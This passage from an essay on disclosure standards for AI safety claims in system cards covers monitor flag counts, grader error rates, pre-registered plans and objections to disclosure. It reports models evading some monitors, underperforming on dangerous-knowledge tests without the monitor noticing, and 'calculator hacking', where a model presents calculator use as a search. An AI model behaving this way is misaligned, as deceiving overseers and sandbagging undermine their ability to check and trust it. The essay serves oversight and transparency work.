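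> We replayed 54,218 past coding tasks from inside OpenAI in a simulation with each model. Our monitor flagged severe misbehaviour 34 times (0.063%) for GPT-6 Astra and 73 times (0.135%) for GPT-5.6 Sol, a reduction of 53% (95% confidence interval about 30% to 69%). This reduction may not carry over to customers' use.

The card already contains everything in this sentence except the interval, and OpenAI could calculate a better interval from its records of individual tasks. The sentence uses "flagged" rather than "misbehaved" because nobody outside the company knows how often the monitor was wrong.

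That sentence is too long for most launch posts. A short form needs the behaviour, both rates, the name of the old model, the number and kind of tasks, and the interval, with a link to the twelve answers:

> Across 54,218 simulated internal coding tasks, our monitor flagged severe misbehaviour in 0.063% of tasks for Astra and 0.135% for GPT-5.6 Sol (95% interval for the reduction: 30% to 69%).

This is 28 words, four more than OpenAI used. When a model has no failures, the short form should instead give the number of runs and the upper limit on the true failure rate. For the test of OpenAI's dots agents with misleading hints, it would be "0 of 151 tasks, consistent with a true rate of up to about 2%".

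Some claims, such as a claim to have the world's "most intelligent and aligned model", don't fit the short form because they have no failure rate. To use the form, the company would have to choose a behaviour and name the models it tested, which would produce a narrower claim that readers could check.

### If a regulator could require only four items

The four should be counts (item 7), the plan and full list of tests (5), the grader (6) and the configuration (3).

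Counts come first because readers can learn so much from them. To report failures for both models, a company almost has to name the older one, and readers can use the counts to calculate the absolute reduction and a rough confidence interval. Counts are also the easiest item to provide, since the company needed them to calculate its percentage.

The full list of tests is necessary because outsiders cannot reconstruct it. It would also partly cover item 9, since a company that had to list every test would have to include those on over-refusal and those where the new model did worse.

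A safety improvement claim should disclose the grader and the configuration because changing either can make an unchanged model look safer. The configuration can also determine whether a new model looks as safe as its predecessor or clearly less safe, as it did for Claude Fable 5.1.

The origin of the test set was the hardest item to leave out. When a developer has built a test from the old model's failures, the test's origin matters more than the configuration. A regulator that mostly sees claims based on such tests should require disclosure of the origin instead of the configuration.

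The Astra simulation does worse on the short list than on the full one. OpenAI fully disclosed only the counts. It partly disclosed the grader and the configuration, and it published neither a plan nor a full list of tests.

### Secret tests and private data

The list doesn't require developers to publish their prompts, which could spoil the tests or help attackers. The only details required about the prompts are their number and source, and an attacker learns nothing useful from the fact that half of a set came from a program that OpenAI kept out of training. To show what a test is like, a developer can print an example with the dangerous parts removed. McCaslin and colleagues give a sample question about modifying a pathogen, with the pathogen's name and the characteristic to be enhanced blacked out. A reader can still see what kind of knowledge the question tests and how detailed an answer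 has to be.

A grader's error rates are more sensitive, because a company that reveals which misbehaviour its monitor misses is telling attackers what to try. OpenAI has already accepted some of this risk by reporting in the Astra card that the first layer of its production monitor caught almost none of the cases in which a model followed instructions to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge. An overall error rate for each model would reveal much less.

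If even an overall rate is too sensitive to publish, a government institute can vouch for it. Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that a company's inability to allow even a confidential review is itself evidence about the claim.

The objection holds for tests that use private conversations. OpenAI acknowledges on its alignment blog that labs usually can't share such data with outside researchers, although it is the most informative evidence about how their models behave. Researchers can use public collections of conversations instead, but the results are less accurate. OpenAI's forecasts were wrong by an average factor of 2.44 when it used one such collection, WildChat, compared with 1.75 when it used its own recent data. With full disclosure under the list, outsiders would know how OpenAI ran the coding simulation, but only an auditor with access to the company's systems could repeat it.

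### Time before a release

Companies often finish testing shortly before a release, so every new reporting duty takes time away from testing. But most of the twelve items are facts the company already has, such as the old model's version, the number of prompts and the settings. McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers for their own, longer list and found that many criteria needed only a few sentences. Vishwarupe and colleagues estimate that a full inventory of a paper's safety claims could take several hours.

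Checking the grader takes longer. The monitor in the coding simulation produced 107 severe flags across the two models. If a reviewer spent 15 minutes on each, reading them all would take about 27 hours of work, which a small team could finish in a day.

Finding the cases the monitor missed is harder. If it missed as many severe cases as it caught, a random sample of 1,000 of the more than 108,000 turns without a severe flag would contain about one missed case. Reviewers would do better to check the roughly 17,900 turns with milder flags, where misjudged severe cases are most likely to be. They could also give the monitor invented severe cases and count how many it catches. OpenAI already uses invented cases to validate its monitor, so it could publish the result with little extra work.

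The objection is strongest for outside testing. If a company releases a model after three days of testing, Apollo Research cannot get more time with it before release, however well the testing is planned. The UK's AI Security Institute also had limited time with Astra and could not finish testing how well monitors detect the model's misbehaviour when it works as an agent.

A company that won't delay a release can still mark an item as pending, give a date for the answer, and make a weaker claim until then. STREAM also asks companies to state how long they allowed for interpreting the results before release. This lets readers judge a result studied for two days differently from one studied for two months.

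### Bad publicity for candid companies

A company that publishes its failures gives critics and journalists much more to write about than one that leaves them out. OpenAI reported in Astra's system card that the model could evade some monitors, and the news site Transformer then used the card's admissions to argue that such a model would be very hard to monitor or control.

The coverage also shows why a company should keep old versions of its card online. Transformer quotes OpenAI as writing that if the model tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". In the current card, the sentence ends with "reliably", which weakens the admission. Either Transformer left the word out or OpenAI added it later, and the change log lists no such edit. A copy of the first version would show which happened.

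If every company used the same disclosure list, reporting bad results would put a company at less of a disadvantage, because readers could compare those results with the entries its rivals left blank. A careful buyer should worry more about a blank entry for the grader's error rates than about a published error rate of 10%.

But this depends on every company using the list. While it is voluntary, the first company to fill it in will look worse than competitors that don't, so the objection still applies. Large customers could press companies to use the list by asking for the twelve answers before signing a contract, much as journal editors pressed researchers to register trials. It is also unclear how much disclosure hurts a company. Critical articles about OpenAI's disclosures are easy to find, but they don't show whether it lost any customers as a result.

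### Box-ticking

A company could answer all twelve questions and still mislead its readers. If the 54,218 coding tasks had all been too simple for any model to go wrong, OpenAI could have reported the result perfectly and learned nothing about safety. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a report can meet their standard even if its tests are badly flawed. The standard covers only the quality of the reporting, and they warn against using it to judge whether a model is safe. The twelve questions have the same limit, so a company should not be able to advertise answering all of them as a sign that its model is safe.

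Specific questions are harder to answer without giving real information. McCaslin and colleagues avoided vague questions. For example, they asked about the expertise of the people who wrote a test, rather than whether a report describes how the company developed it. Most of the twelve items likewise call for a number, a date or a name. Item 6 requires an error rate, so "We validated our grader" would not satisfy it.

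Readers also have to agree on what counts as an answer. Five people tried a near-final version of STREAM on two real reports, and its developers then clarified the wording. Nobody has tested the twelve items this way, and some of the marks in the Astra table are debatable. A stricter reader might, for example, call the test set only partly disclosed, since OpenAI doesn't say when the tasks took place or how many it excluded because it could not reconstruct them.

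A bigger risk is that companies ignore the list. Reuel and colleagues observe that developers have rarely used documentation forms they must fill in by hand, partly because the forms repeat work already done for system cards. The twelve answers should therefore be part of the system card instead of a separate document. Even then, a list that nobody checks will probably achieve no more than CONSORT did in journals that recommended it without enforcing it.

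### Plans for a model that keeps changing

A developer can test and retrain a model as often as it likes, then write a one-page plan before the final comparison. The plan names the two models, their settings, the prompts, the grader and the main outcome. A plan written at the start of training would be out of date long before the release because the model keeps changing. If the new model does badly and is retrained, the developer writes a new plan and reports both rounds in the card.

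OpenAI's researchers have shown that an AI company can work this way. To forecast how GPT-5.4 would behave in ChatGPT, they fixed the grading instructions for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, registered three hypotheses, and made their forecasts before looking at the real rates. The forecasts were not strictly pre-release predictions, because they included a change the researchers made to the method after GPT-5.4's release, but the researchers still hadn't seen the real rates when they made that change.

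The data did not support the hypothesis that the simulation would predict failure rates better than simply assuming that the previous model's rates would continue (p = 0.66). The simulation did beat forecasts from tests with challenging prompts, but the result was only narrowly significant (p = 0.047). The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a browser tool as a calculator and presents this as a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the actual rate was 35.2.

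Without a registered plan, the researchers could have left out the failed hypothesis, and no reader would have known. They also suggest that companies publish such forecasts in system cards and later report their accuracy.

In Reuel and colleagues' reporting format, commitments like these go in a separate registration that the report can link to. The same arrangement would suit a system card, as long as someone other than the developer holds a dated copy of the registration. A company that doesn't want competitors to see its plan could deposit it with a government institute until release day.

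Developers should be free to add outcomes that weren't in their plan, as long as they declare them, as CONSORT allows. A plan can't include problems that nobody has thought of. For example, calculator hacking was new when it appeared in GPT-5.1, and a rule against unplanned outcomes would have kept it out of the results.

Part of the objection still stands. A developer that retrains a model after each failed comparison learns something about the test every time, and a new plan doesn't undo that. The developer would need fresh prompts for each round, which are cheap when the test uses ordinary traffic but expensive when experts have to write every scenario by hand.
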